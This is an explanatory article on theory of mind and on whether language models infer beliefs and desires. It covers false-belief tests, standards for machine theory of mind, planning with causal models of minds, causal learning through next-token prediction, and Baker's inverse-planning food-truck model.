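# Theory of mind in AI systems: whether models infer what others believe and want

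## What theory of mind is and how it is tested

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute perceptions, beliefs and desires to others and to use them to explain, predict or influence what they do. The term comes from a study of a chimpanzee by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself and to others". They called it a "theory" because mental states cannot be observed directly and have to be inferred, and because the inferred states can be used to predict behaviour. Developmental psychologists soon applied the idea to young children, and in recent years researchers have given the tests developed for children to AI systems that read and write text.

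Mental states include perceptions, beliefs, desires, goals and intentions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching expectantly through her purse. An onlooker assumes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. Suppose she has just heard the phone ring. Hearing the ring is a perception. Her belief is what she takes to be true, that the phone is in the purse. Her desire is to talk to her sister, who she thinks is calling. Her goal is the outcome she is working towards at the moment, which is to have the phone in her hand. Her intention is the course of action she has settled on, which is to empty the purse pocket by pocket. If the phone is really in her coat, her belief is false, but she will keep searching the purse.

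### Why the tests use false beliefs

Premack and Woodruff tested whether a chimpanzee makes such inferences. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four half-minute videotapes of a human actor trying to reach bananas. The bananas hung overhead, lay outside the cage, lay behind a box, or lay behind a box loaded with cement blocks. The trainer froze each tape near its end, gave Sarah two photographs, one showing a solution, and left the room so that he could not give away the answer. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks.

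Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah had inferred that the actor wanted the bananas and knew something about how to reach them. They conceded that this experiment could not rule out other explanations. Sarah had often reached and climbed for things in her own cage, so she might have picked the photograph that completed a familiar sequence, or the one that showed what she would have done herself.

Several commentators, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw a further difficulty, which *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) illustrates with an example. If you know that there is chocolate in the basket and you see someone looking for food, you may expect that person to look in the basket. Your prediction is correct, but you could have made it just by knowing where the chocolate was, without considering what the person believed. Predictions based on someone's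 beliefs match predictions based on the facts when those beliefs are true, but differ when a relevant belief is false.

In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test for children on this reasoning, using a story about a boy whose chocolate is moved while he is out. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith used a simpler version in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985) to compare autistic children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. This version has since become the standard one. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

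A child who answers "the basket" is going by what Sally thinks, while a child who answers "the box" is going by where the marble really is, as though Sally must know it too. Experimenters usually add control questions about where the marble is now and where it was at the start, because a child who missed the move would also say "the basket" without having considered Sally's false belief. Leslie (2000) points out that the prediction also depends on Sally's desire for the marble. If she did not want it, knowing where she thinks it is would not help us predict where she will look.

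The other common test is the unexpected-contents task. An experimenter shows a child a crayon box, the child says that it contains crayons, and the box turns out to hold candies. The experimenter then asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box. Answering "crayons" shows that the child can credit Mary with a belief that the child now knows is wrong. The experimenter can also ask what the child thought was in the box before it was opened. Young children wrongly answer "candies" to both questions.

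### When children pass

Wimmer and Perner tested children aged three to nine. According to their abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the 3–4-year-olds, 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of the sketches they saw. Later work puts the change somewhat earlier. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies and found that children do worse than chance up to about 41 months, are right half the time at about 44 months, and do better than chance from about 48 months. The youngest children do worse than chance because they consistently choose the object's true location, whereas confused children would guess and be right about half the time. The meta-analysis found no significant difference between tests using a moved object and a deceptive box, or between those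 using a doll and a real person.

Researchers disagree about whether much younger children already understand false beliefs. Some have claimed that infants do, based on where 15-month-olds look, but the findings conflict. According to the Open Encyclopedia, most researchers still think children acquire theory of mind in the preschool years. Understanding false beliefs is also a fairly late step within those years. Western children typically learn first that people can want different things, then that they can hold different beliefs, then that someone can be ignorant of a fact, and finally that someone can be mistaken about it.

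Bloom and German object to using one task to measure the whole ability. To pass, a child has to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a parallel task about an out-of-date photograph, which involves no false belief, so their difficulty may not be specific to beliefs. And children too young to pass can pretend, follow another person's gaze and work out what a speaker is referring to. Bloom and German conclude that failure is weak evidence that a child lacks theory of mind, but that success is informative. Treating success as informative is reasonable for a toddler or a chimpanzee but much less safe for a machine, for reasons discussed below.

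### Beliefs about beliefs

Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief, and adding one event to the story is enough to test for it. As Sally leaves, she looks back through the window and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne does not notice her. The question is now where Anne thinks Sally will look.

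| Question | Sally sees nothing | Sally watches unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the marble? | box | box |
| Where will Sally look? | basket | box |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | basket | basket |

In the original story the last two questions have the same answer, so someone who just reports Sally's belief gets the second-order question right by luck. In the altered story only someone who distinguishes what Sally believes from what Anne thinks Sally believes can answer both correctly. Perner and Wimmer studied second-order beliefs in children between 5 and 10 in *John thinks that Mary thinks that…* (1985). One can keep adding layers (Sally thinks that Anne thinks that Sally thinks…), though Premack and Woodruff reckoned that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

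### Putting the test to a language model

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the procedure. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model learns from a vast quantity of documents to predict each token from those before it. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer that human raters prefer. A reasoning model is a language model whose additional training leads it to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Although text prediction doesn't teach psychology directly, the text is full of people who want things, misunderstand one another and lie.

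A researcher can give such a system the Sally-Anne test by typing the story and the question, then comparing the reply with the correct answer. Researchers can also leave a sentence unfinished ("Sally will look for the marble in the…") and see whether the model assigns a higher probability to "basket" or to "box". One story proves little, so researchers write many versions with different names, objects and places, and report the share that the model gets right.

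Theory of mind tests work differently in text than with dolls. A child watching a puppet show picks out what matters for herself, whereas a reader gets only the details the writer chose to include. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) illustrates this with a story about Sam, who finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the story adds that Sam cannot smell or taste the contents, a reader may wonder why this was mentioned and conclude that Sam must be relying on the label, though the same facts would go unnoticed in an acted scene.

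### Two standards for saying that a machine has it

Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement over whether machines have theory of mind to two standards for having it. Under the first, a machine must infer the same mental states from someone's actions as a person would. Under the second, it must also use the same process as a person to infer them. A stricter version of the second requires that shared process to work like a theory, in which the observer has a model of how beliefs and desires produce actions and uses it to reason backwards from an action to its most likely mental cause.

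They use multiplication as a comparison. A program that looks up products in a stored table and one that carries out long multiplication may give the same answers on an exam. Either program will do for someone who only wants the products, but the exam mark doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the program has learned to multiply as people do.

The same goes for the Sally and Anne test. Two simple programs could each answer forty out of forty standard stories correctly, one by always naming the first place the story mentions, the other by recording who saw each event and updating only those characters' beliefs about where the marble is. Both would meet the first standard on those stories, but their scores wouldn't show whether either meets the second. A story in which Sally watches the move would separate them, since the first program would still answer "the basket". But its programmer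 could then add a rule for stories that contain the word "watches", and the scores would be level again. Success therefore means less for a machine than Bloom and German allow it to mean for a child, because a machine may have been patched after earlier tests or trained on several thousand similar stories, and a two-year-old has not.

Some shortcuts are subtler. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which a character leaves her fork in the kitchen and someone moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that she will look in the kitchen by relying only on the fact that forks are usually kept there.

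Even when a child answers a false-belief test correctly, the answer does not show how the child reached it. *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* proposes that children can do well on these tests without understanding beliefs. A child might reason that Sally did not see the marble being moved, so she does not know where it is and will look in the wrong place. If there are only two places to look, the child can then infer that she will choose the basket. The debate is partly about why some children fail tests in which the character's belief is true. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) argue that these failures come from difficulties with the task and underestimate what the children understand. If they are right, the failures do not count against the usual view that children who pass false-belief tests understand beliefs.

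Hu and colleagues prefer the second standard because nobody could list all the behaviour that theory of mind makes possible, so a test has to target whatever produces it. This seems right for a scientific question, but it raises problems. Psychologists do not agree on what *f* is in people. Besides the theory-like account, some hold that we imagine ourselves in the other person's place, and others that we read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. It is also unclear what would count as the same process in a brain and in an artificial neural network. The altered stories that expose shortcuts are also harder in other ways. Someone who does not work out that one can see through clear plastic will misjudge what Sam believes, even though they may be able to reason about beliefs. Hu and colleagues therefore ask for control questions that isolate such demands, and for researchers to measure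 human scores instead of assuming that people get everything right.

Neither standard quite fits a machine that tracks what others believe but not in the way people do. Keller and Eisenmann cite researchers who expect this of language models, because the models take in the world so differently from people.

### Spectators and participants

In all the tests described so far, except for the questions about the child's own past belief, the subject answers questions about someone in a story or film. These are spectator tests, because the subject's answers don't affect what happens. Sally looks in the same place whatever the child says. In an interactive test, the subject's messages or moves do affect what happens, so it has to act on what it infers about the other party.

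Bloom and German describe a 1996 study by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds had to ask a parent for help getting an attractive toy from a high shelf. The parent had sometimes been present when the toy was put there and sometimes been away. Children named the toy and gestured towards its place more often when the parent had not seen where it went. Though two years too young to pass the usual test, they adapted their requests to what their parent knew without being asked about it.

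Researchers often use games to test theory of mind in adults and machines. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts stories about fictional characters with games in which the participant is part of the interaction. In one of these, the inspection game, an employee chooses each round whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. An employee can estimate from past rounds how likely an inspection is. A more careful employee realizes that the employer is also keeping track and considers what the employer now expects, forming a second-order belief that earns points in this game. The experimenter can also set how deeply the opponent reasons, which is difficult to do in a story.

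But testing children as participants does not by itself reveal the process behind their behavior. The children in O'Neill's study may have understood what their parents knew, or they may have learned to point more for someone who has just come into the room because this had got them toys before, without understanding why it worked.

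## Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022): theory of mind as a tool for planning

*Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) is a review article about people, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The authors ran no experiment on an AI system, so the article cannot show that language models infer what anyone believes or wants. They mention AI only in passing. They cite *Machine theory of mind* (Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018) among examples of predicting actions statistically from many earlier observations, note that reward alone can train neural networks to do complex tasks, and use MuZero, a game-playing program, to illustrate a point about abstraction.

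Ho and colleagues think theory of mind is a tool for planning as well as for prediction. People use what they know about minds to teach, mislead and cheer each other up, all of which require choosing an action that will change what the other person thinks or feels. Psychologists have mostly treated theory of mind as a way of predicting what people will do, as the false-belief tests reflect, and Ho and colleagues think this is too narrow.

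Ho and colleagues define theory of mind more narrowly than is usual in the tests. They define it as a causal model of the mind, which represents how perceptions, beliefs and desires combine to produce actions and feelings. With such a model, one can predict what would happen if someone intervened and changed one of these things. This definition is close to the stricter of the two standards that Hu and colleagues describe, since predicting people correctly by other means does not count as theory of mind.

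### Predicting Harold and redirecting him

The food truck in their example comes from a 2017 experiment by Baker and colleagues. Harold usually buys lunch from a Lebanese truck. He saw it in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace knows it has moved, but Harold doesn't. The question is where he will go at lunchtime.

Grace can predict where Harold will go by reasoning about what causes his actions. Harold saw the truck in the north lot and has no reason to think it has left, so he believes it is still there. He wants Lebanese food. Someone with that belief and that desire will walk north, and Grace can also foresee that he will be disappointed.

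Grace could get the same answer without considering causes. After enough lunches with Harold, she may have noticed that when he wants Lebanese food, he goes to wherever he last saw the truck. Ho and colleagues call this kind of knowledge a predictive model. It records which events go together or follow one another, but not what causes them, and it is enough to pass a false-belief test. It is less useful in unfamiliar situations. Grace might know from experience how Harold reacts when he finds no truck, but not how he would react to a gorilla or to his grandmother.

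Now suppose that Grace wants Harold to get his lunch, so she has to send him to the south lot. Some invented numbers show why a good predictive model will not help her. The truck is in the south lot on half of all days, Harold normally knows where it is, and he uses the south door of their building only when the truck is on that side. Grace's record of 100 days might look like this:

| | Truck south (50 days) | Truck north (50 days) |
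|---|---|---|
| Harold leaves by the south door | 40 | 0 |
| Harold leaves by another door | 10 | 50 |
| Harold goes to the south lot | 50 | 0 |

On all 40 days when Harold used the south door, he went to the south lot. If Grace sees him use that door, she can be certain where he is going:

P(south lot | south door) = 40/40 = 1

Suppose instead that she locks the other doors every day, so that he has to use the south one. He will still walk to wherever he thinks the truck is, and that is the south lot on only 50 days out of 100:

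P(south lot | do(south door)) = 50/100 = 1/2

The "do" marks something Grace brings about rather than observes. Today, when Harold believes the truck is in the north lot, the probability is zero. He will come out of the south door and walk round the building.

The door Harold uses predicts his destination so well because his belief about the truck determines both. If the other doors are locked, his belief no longer determines which door he uses, but it still determines where he goes. To change his destination, Grace has to change his belief, for example by telling him to look out of the south window, from which he can see the truck. Ho and colleagues give a simpler example in which an alarm clock predicts when the newspaper will arrive, but setting the alarm for three in the morning will not bring the paper any earlier.

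They then make Grace's task harder. She must get Harold to the truck without Luke finding out about it. Luke shares their office and would overhear the truth, so she tells a white lie, that someone is giving away T-shirts in the south lot. Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so he goes alone and sees the truck. Grace could not get the idea of mentioning T-shirts from her record of past lunches. She can come up with it because she knows that people go somewhere because of a belief only if they also have a desire that gives them a reason to go.

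People can also influence one another without planning. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain turn of phrase, and she enjoys his smile, she may start using the phrase more often without asking why it works. This is a habit, an action chosen because it was rewarded before, with no model of its consequences. Computer scientists call this kind of learning model-free reinforcement learning. Plans can become habits. If Grace had to direct Harold to the truck every day, she would soon do it by routine. People may also keep up a habit after they stop wanting its result, because they act without considering the result. O'Neill's study of two-year-olds and their parents did not rule out habit as an explanation.

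| | Predicting what Harold will do | Getting Harold to do something else |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | Works in familiar situations | Fails, because it does not separate causes from signs |
| Habit | Fails, because it contains no expectation of what comes next | Works where the same action has worked before |
| Causal model | Works, also in new situations | Works, also in new situations |

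A third use of the causal model is moral judgement. Whether Harold forgives the lie about the T-shirts will depend on whether he thinks Grace meant to help him or to play a prank. The causal model also takes the most effort to use. Ho and colleagues suspect that people rely on all three methods, that they influence each other largely out of habit from day to day, and that they plan when they have a new goal or face a new obstacle.

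### What planning demands

Prediction is easier than planning. Grace can predict by working forward from the present situation to the most likely outcome. When she plans, she is usually looking for an action that will bring about something unlikely, so she has to imagine many possibilities, keep the promising ones in mind and compare them. The number of possibilities also grows quickly. If she could say ten different things at each of four points in a conversation, there would be 10,000 possible sequences. People plan slowly, and they plan worse when they are also thinking about something else.

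Ho and colleagues infer from this that a theory of mind used for planning should be abstract, meaning that it leaves out detail that makes no difference to the choice of action. For example, "Harold wants Lebanese food" leaves out whether he craves a particular dish or just likes the service at the truck. For Grace's purposes, telling him that the food is poisoned and filling him up with pizza are equivalent, because either would remove the desire. Programmers who build game-playing systems have found that planning more than a few steps ahead becomes unworkable if the program's model of the game is too detailed. MuZero learns its model of the game together with its method of planning, so it can keep only the information that matters for choosing moves.

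The model should also have structure, so that its parts can be recombined. Grace can change Harold's belief while leaving his desire alone, and she can split the task of making him happy into smaller ones, starting with changing what he thinks about the truck. She can also represent one mental state inside another. The T-shirt plan would be easier if Harold could guess her goal, but he would then need to represent a goal that is itself about his beliefs. To compare what Luke thinks Harold believes with what Harold does believe, she has to represent the two separately, as in the second-order version of the Sally-Anne story.

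Even with a good model, Grace has too many options to consider them all. She could email Harold, show him a photograph, pay him, send his grandmother to the south lot or spread a rumour that the truck has gone bankrupt. People seem to start with options that come readily to mind because they have been useful or common before, then discard those that do not fit the circumstances. Once Luke is in the room, for example, Grace should drop the idea of telling Harold the truth aloud and try something else, such as passing him a note.

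Much of this comes from research on planning in physical tasks and in AI. It is a reasonable account of what a planner with limited capacity would need, but experiments have only begun to test whether people's understanding of minds has these features.

### Evidence from people

Some of the evidence comes from brain imaging. When people follow a story or film that requires understanding the characters' minds, activity rises in the temporo-parietal junction, a region above and behind the ear, and in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Ho and colleagues report that the same regions are active when people choose words for a partner in a cooperative game or invent misleading clues for an opponent. Spontaneous deception also engages areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex associated with effortful choice, which fits the idea that planning takes effort. When researchers disrupted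 the right temporo-parietal junction with magnetic pulses, people took less account of mental states in their moral judgements.

Ho, Saxe and Cushman acknowledge limits to this evidence. The planning tasks in these studies offered a narrow range of goals and actions, so nobody had to search through many options as Grace does. Few studies have compared prediction and intervention directly. Activity in the same region also does not show that the brain does the same thing in both cases. The experiment with magnetic pulses is stronger evidence than the scans because the pulses changed people's judgements, but it tested moral judgement rather than planning.

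Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, studied planning more directly by comparing people who were simply doing a task with people who were also showing someone how it works. They start from someone who acts only to get what she wants. An observer watches her and asks which facts and goals would make her actions sensible, a kind of reasoning called inverse planning. Writing *D* for what she does, *W* for how the environment works and *G* for her goals, the observer's conclusion is

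P(*W*, *G* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *W*, *G*) × P(*W*, *G*)

An observer who watches someone act finds a combination of facts and goals more credible if it was already plausible and would have led that person to act as she did. A demonstrator anticipates this inference, so she chooses her actions partly for their practical results and partly for what the observer will conclude from them.

In the first experiment, 58 people recruited online moved a circle across a grid of coloured tiles. A yellow tile earned 10 points and ended the round, and white tiles didn't change the score. Orange, purple and blue tiles could each be safe, like white, or dangerous, losing the player 2 points, so there were eight possible combinations. After practising, everyone played a round with each combination, knowing which colours were safe. Half of them just played, while the other half were also told that another person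 would watch their moves without seeing the points and then play on a new grid, and that this partner's points would count towards the participant's own pay.

People who just played took efficient routes, while those showing a partner the rules crossed coloured tiles more often and visited more colours. A mathematical model that planned only for points adequately explained the first group's routes, and adding the observer's beliefs to it did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.15). For the second group, the improvement was highly significant (p < 10⁻³⁹). New participants then watched recordings of the routes and judged which colours were safe. Their odds of being right were about 1.5 times as high when the player had been trying to show the rules. Telling them that the player was trying to communicate also raised the odds, by a factor of 1.14.

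These results leave open how much the demonstrators were thinking about the observer's mind. They might just have shown more evidence, without considering how someone would interpret their intentions. A second experiment with 80 people distinguishes these possibilities. Reaching the goal now earned 50 points, while each step lost the player 1 point and each red tile lost them 10. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried the player over the next tile. They worked three times in four in rounds where the jumpers were strong, and one time in four in rounds where they were weak. Thirty-nine participants just played, while 41 also had to show a partner which kind of jumper it was, winning or losing 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

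To see why this helps, imagine a red tile just beyond a jumper, with a detour that costs four extra steps. If the jumpers are strong, jumping costs 2.5 points on average (a quarter of 10), so it is better than walking round. If they are weak, it costs 7.5, so it is worse. Suppose the player jumps and lands on the red tile. An observer who only counts outcomes will take this as evidence for weak jumpers. If he started out undecided, he now thinks there is just a one in four chance that they are strong. An observer who thinks about intentions also asks why she tried it. Say that players attempt such a jump 90% of the time with strong jumpers and 10% of the time with weak ones. The probability that the jumpers are strong is then

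(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75

So an observer who reasons about what the player was trying to do can infer from a risky jump that the jumpers are strong, even if the jump fails.

The researchers simulated demonstrators for both kinds of observer. Both simulated demonstrators jumped more than a player with no audience, but only the one whose observer considered intentions took more risky jumps. Human demonstrators also did both. They made about 0.7 more jumps per round than people who just played, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. Another 320 participants watched the recordings, and their odds of identifying the jumpers correctly were more than twice as high when the demonstrations were meant for a partner. This time it made no difference whether they knew the player was trying to communicate.

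The risky jumps are good evidence that people consider how others will interpret their actions, but weaker evidence that they work this out afresh each time. The researchers describe the problem that demonstrators solve and say they are not committed to any account of the mental steps. Adults have had years of practice at exaggerating their movements when they demonstrate something, and the 2022 review raises the possibility that considering an audience becomes automatic. In the second experiment, the model that included an observer's beliefs also gave a significantly better fit for people who just played, though the improvement was much smaller. The participants also had an easier task than Grace, because they could move in only four directions, they knew what their partner needed to learn, and nobody else was listening.

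### Can a system trained to predict learn about causes?

Training a language model to predict text does not necessarily make it a predictive model in Ho and colleagues' sense, because the term describes what a system represents rather than how it learned. Researchers disagree about whether such training can produce knowledge of causes.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that neural networks trained to predict can learn only associations. A mathematical result called the causal hierarchy theorem supports this argument. As Richens and Everitt (2024) summarize it in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, observational data alone almost never determine the effects of all possible interventions. Grace's table shows the difficulty. Someone who knew only which door Harold used and where he ended up could explain the figures just as well by supposing that using the south door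 causes him to go to the south lot. That person would predict Harold's movements as accurately as Grace does, but would wrongly expect locking a door to change where he ends up.

Recording more facts narrows the possible explanations. In *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, Math and Lienhart report that models trained to predict the next item in a sequence implicitly learn which events are independent of each other once others are known. Math and Lienhart use this to look for causes. In Grace's table, once we know where the truck is, Harold's choice of door adds no information, because when the truck is in the south lot he goes there whichever door he uses. This counts against the idea that the door draws him. But the same pattern would appear if using the south door made the truck drive to the south lot. We reject that explanation because of what we know about trucks,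 which isn't recorded in the table.

The argument against prediction is weaker when the data include interventions. If Grace had locked the other doors on some of the 100 days and recorded this, even a pure predictor would have to learn that Harold's use of the south door means less on those days. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, point out that ordinary text is full of such records. They quote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where Alice eats a cake and finds out what it does to her. A system that reads such text learns passively, but it reads about people doing things and seeing what happens.

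To test whether this is enough, they invented a simple language for describing 59,049 small systems, each with four variables that could raise or lower one another. Some strings in this language gave the noisy results of interventions. Others gave answers to counterfactual questions about what the variables would have been if someone had set one of them to a different value. They trained a network to predict the next item in these strings. For 1,000 of the systems, the training strings contained only the results of interventions. The network could still answer counterfactual questions about these systems, with an average error of 0.016 on a scale from −10 to 10. Always giving the average answer would have produced an error of 2.237.

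They also looked for the causal links inside the network using probes, simple classifiers trained on its internal activity. Partway through the network, the probes identified the links with 45% to 100% accuracy, depending on the link, compared with 33% for guessing. In the example they report, altering one link in the network's activity changed its answers as the same change to the real system would have. Richens and Everitt point to a similar earlier finding with the board game Othello. A network trained to predict legal moves had formed an internal record of the board, and when researchers edited the record, its predictions changed to match.

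This is good evidence that training by prediction does not rule out causal knowledge, but weaker evidence about language models. Butkus and Kriegeskorte call their setting a toy one. The invented language marked every intervention with the word DO, and the network's training data included worked answers for the other 58,049 systems. Ordinary text may not mark interventions, as when a novelist writes that Harold left by the south door without mentioning whether anyone made him do it.

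Systems can also learn how to find causes without being told what they are. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate recordings of an expert. The expert first changed each of five variables to see what happened, then used the results to make one of them as large as possible. In all the recordings, variable D had no influence on variable E. In the test, D was the main influence on E, and the network could change the variables itself. It found the new link by experimenting and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Just watching the variables was not enough. The network's choices were closer to the best strategy than to rules based on correlations, or to repeating whichever action had given the highest value. The researchers also found that Chinchilla, a language model trained only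 to predict text, could apply such strategies to new cases if its prompt contained examples with explanations. In Grace's terms, a model that can ask Harold a question and see his response may be able to learn things about him that it could not learn from reading about him.

Arpit (2026) is more pessimistic about ordinary training. In *CausalNTP*, he argues that networks trained to predict the next token do not learn to rely only on the earlier tokens that are causally relevant, whatever causal order the tokens come in during training. In his experiments, more data and larger networks did not fix this, but a modified training method did. These findings are compatible with those of Butkus and Kriegeskorte, whose network answered questions in a familiar format about familiar kinds of systems, while Arpit is concerned with conditions that differ from those in training. A network might have a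 usable model of what causes what and still make mistakes because of an irrelevant word.

### What success at a task implies

Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must have learned, by whatever means, if it performs well when its environment changes. They prove that any agent that makes nearly the best possible decisions under a large enough set of these changes, called interventions, must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To judge their risks correctly without retraining, she needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition that such an agent has to know how the immediate causes of success affect it, how other things affect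 those causes, and so on up the causal chain.

The proof works by looking at the points where the agent changes its decision. Imagine a gambler who wins 1 point if Harold ends up in the south lot and loses 3 if he does not. The bet is worth taking only if Harold's chance of going south is above 3/4. With probability *q*, Grace walks Harold to the south lot herself, and otherwise she just makes him use the south door. His chance of ending up there is

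*q* + (1 − *q*)/2

which passes 3/4 when *q* passes 1/2. A good gambler will therefore start accepting the bet at that point. From this an outsider can calculate that the door by itself leaves Harold's chance at one half, without ever having asked the gambler about doors. A gambler who thinks that the door sends people south will accept at every value of *q*, and on average will lose a point each time when *q* is zero. Richens and Everitt show that, in almost all environments of the kind they consider, enough mixtures like this one reveal the whole network of causes behind the outcome. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible ones, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate.

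This makes the distinction between prediction and causal knowledge more precise, but it does not settle whether language models have causal knowledge or only predict. The theorem applies to agents that cope with many different interventions, and a given model must first be shown to do so. Richens and Everitt also note that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. The proof shows that an agent's decisions, taken together, contain the same information as a causal model of Harold, but the agent need not have a separate component that serves as that model.

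The theorem also does not cover Grace's problem. It applies only to decisions that do not change the environment, such as the gambler's bet, which has no effect on Harold. Grace is trying to change her environment. Richens and Everitt expect that this restriction can be removed, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that claims this extension in its title.

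Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that do act on their surroundings. They consider agents that can reach goals made up of several steps in order. By offering such an agent a choice between goals and seeing what it does, an outsider can estimate the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

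√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

where *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle and δ is its rate of failure compared with the best possible agent. For an agent that does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps, and an action that works half the time, the error is no more than 0.1. The researchers call what they recover a predictive model. In Ho and colleagues' terms it is a causal one, because it specifies what follows from an action. If an agent only ever pursues immediate results, its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities, however well it does.

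This proof assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, but Grace can't see what Harold believes. So each theorem leaves out part of what makes her task difficult, and neither shows that a system that is good at influencing people must have a causal model of their minds.

### Telling theory of mind from a well-trained predictor

Ho and colleagues end with a list of open questions. One is how to tell whether somebody who correctly predicts another person used theory of mind or a well-trained predictive model. Another is how to tell whether somebody who influences another person used theory of mind or a habit. They do not propose a test for either.

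Their argument does suggest looking at unusual goals and constraints, like the need to keep Luke from finding out, where past experience offers little help. Success in these situations is better evidence than in routine ones. But Grace might have read about the T-shirt trick in a novel, and a language model has read so many stories that it is hard to tell which situations are new to it.

A more informative test would therefore be to change the situation several times and see whether the plan changes with it. If Luke also wants a T-shirt, the lie will send both men to the truck. If Harold already has a drawer full of them, it will send neither. If he has just seen the truck from the window, Grace need not say anything. Someone who understands why the lie works will use it only where it does, instead of repeating it from memory in every case. Testing a language model this way requires a real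 or simulated person for it to influence, whose beliefs and desires the experimenter can vary, as in the MindGames experiments.

Ho and colleagues also ask whether the results of planning with theory of mind can become automatic in people. If they can, Grace may think carefully about Harold's beliefs the first time she sends him to the truck and not at all by the tenth, even though she says exactly the same thing to him both times.

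## Baker's food-truck experiment and programs that infer beliefs and goals

The trucks in the story of Grace and Harold come from an experiment on how people infer someone's beliefs and desires from his actions. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed adults short animations of a student leaving his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the near spot from his door, but a building hides the far one.

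In one scene, the Korean truck is in the near spot and the Lebanese truck is in the far one. The student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this thought that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. They credited him with a desire for something that never appears in the scene and a false belief about where it was. Someone who assumed that people want whatever they walk up to would have said he liked Korean food best, and could not have explained the detour.

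Baker and colleagues built a mathematical model to reproduce these judgements and how sure people were of them. The model uses inverse planning, as Ho, Cushman and colleagues later did for demonstrations, but it infers what the student believed as well as what he wanted.

### Running a planner backwards

The model starts with a planner, which specifies how someone with given beliefs and desires would act. Suppose that a Mexican meal is worth 10 points to the student, a Korean one 5 and a Lebanese one 1, and that each minute of walking costs him 1 point. K is one minute away and the far spot is three. Going to the far spot and then back to K takes five. If he thinks there is a 70% chance that M is in the far spot, and he will settle for K otherwise, his options are worth

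look round the corner: 0.7 × (10 − 3) + 0.3 × (5 − 5) = 4.9

go straight to K: 5 − 1 = 4

People don't always choose the best option, so the planner makes better actions more likely rather than certain. It does this with a formula called softmax:

P(action | belief, desire) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the available actions

The number β sets how reliably the student picks the better option. At zero he chooses at random, and as β grows he gets closer to always choosing the better one. Baker and colleagues tuned β to match people's judgements. With β at 2.5 and the invented values above, he looks round the corner with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2.5 × 0.9)), or about 0.90. If he thought there was only a 30% chance of finding M, looking would be worth 2.1 points, and he would look less than 1% of the time.

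The observer then uses Bayes' rule to reason in the other direction:

P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The last factor is how plausible each combination of belief and desire was before the student moved. The planner supplies the factor before it. The sign ∝ means that the observer rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose that each truck is equally likely to be the student's favourite, and that he behaves as in the scene above. A student who prefers K would rarely walk past it, and one who prefers L would rarely turn back on finding it. With some invented likelihoods, the calculation is:

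| Favourite | Before | Walks past K | Sees L and turns back | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| L | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| M | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.90 |

After the first move, L and M are level at 0.49 each. The observer can choose between them only when the student turns back.

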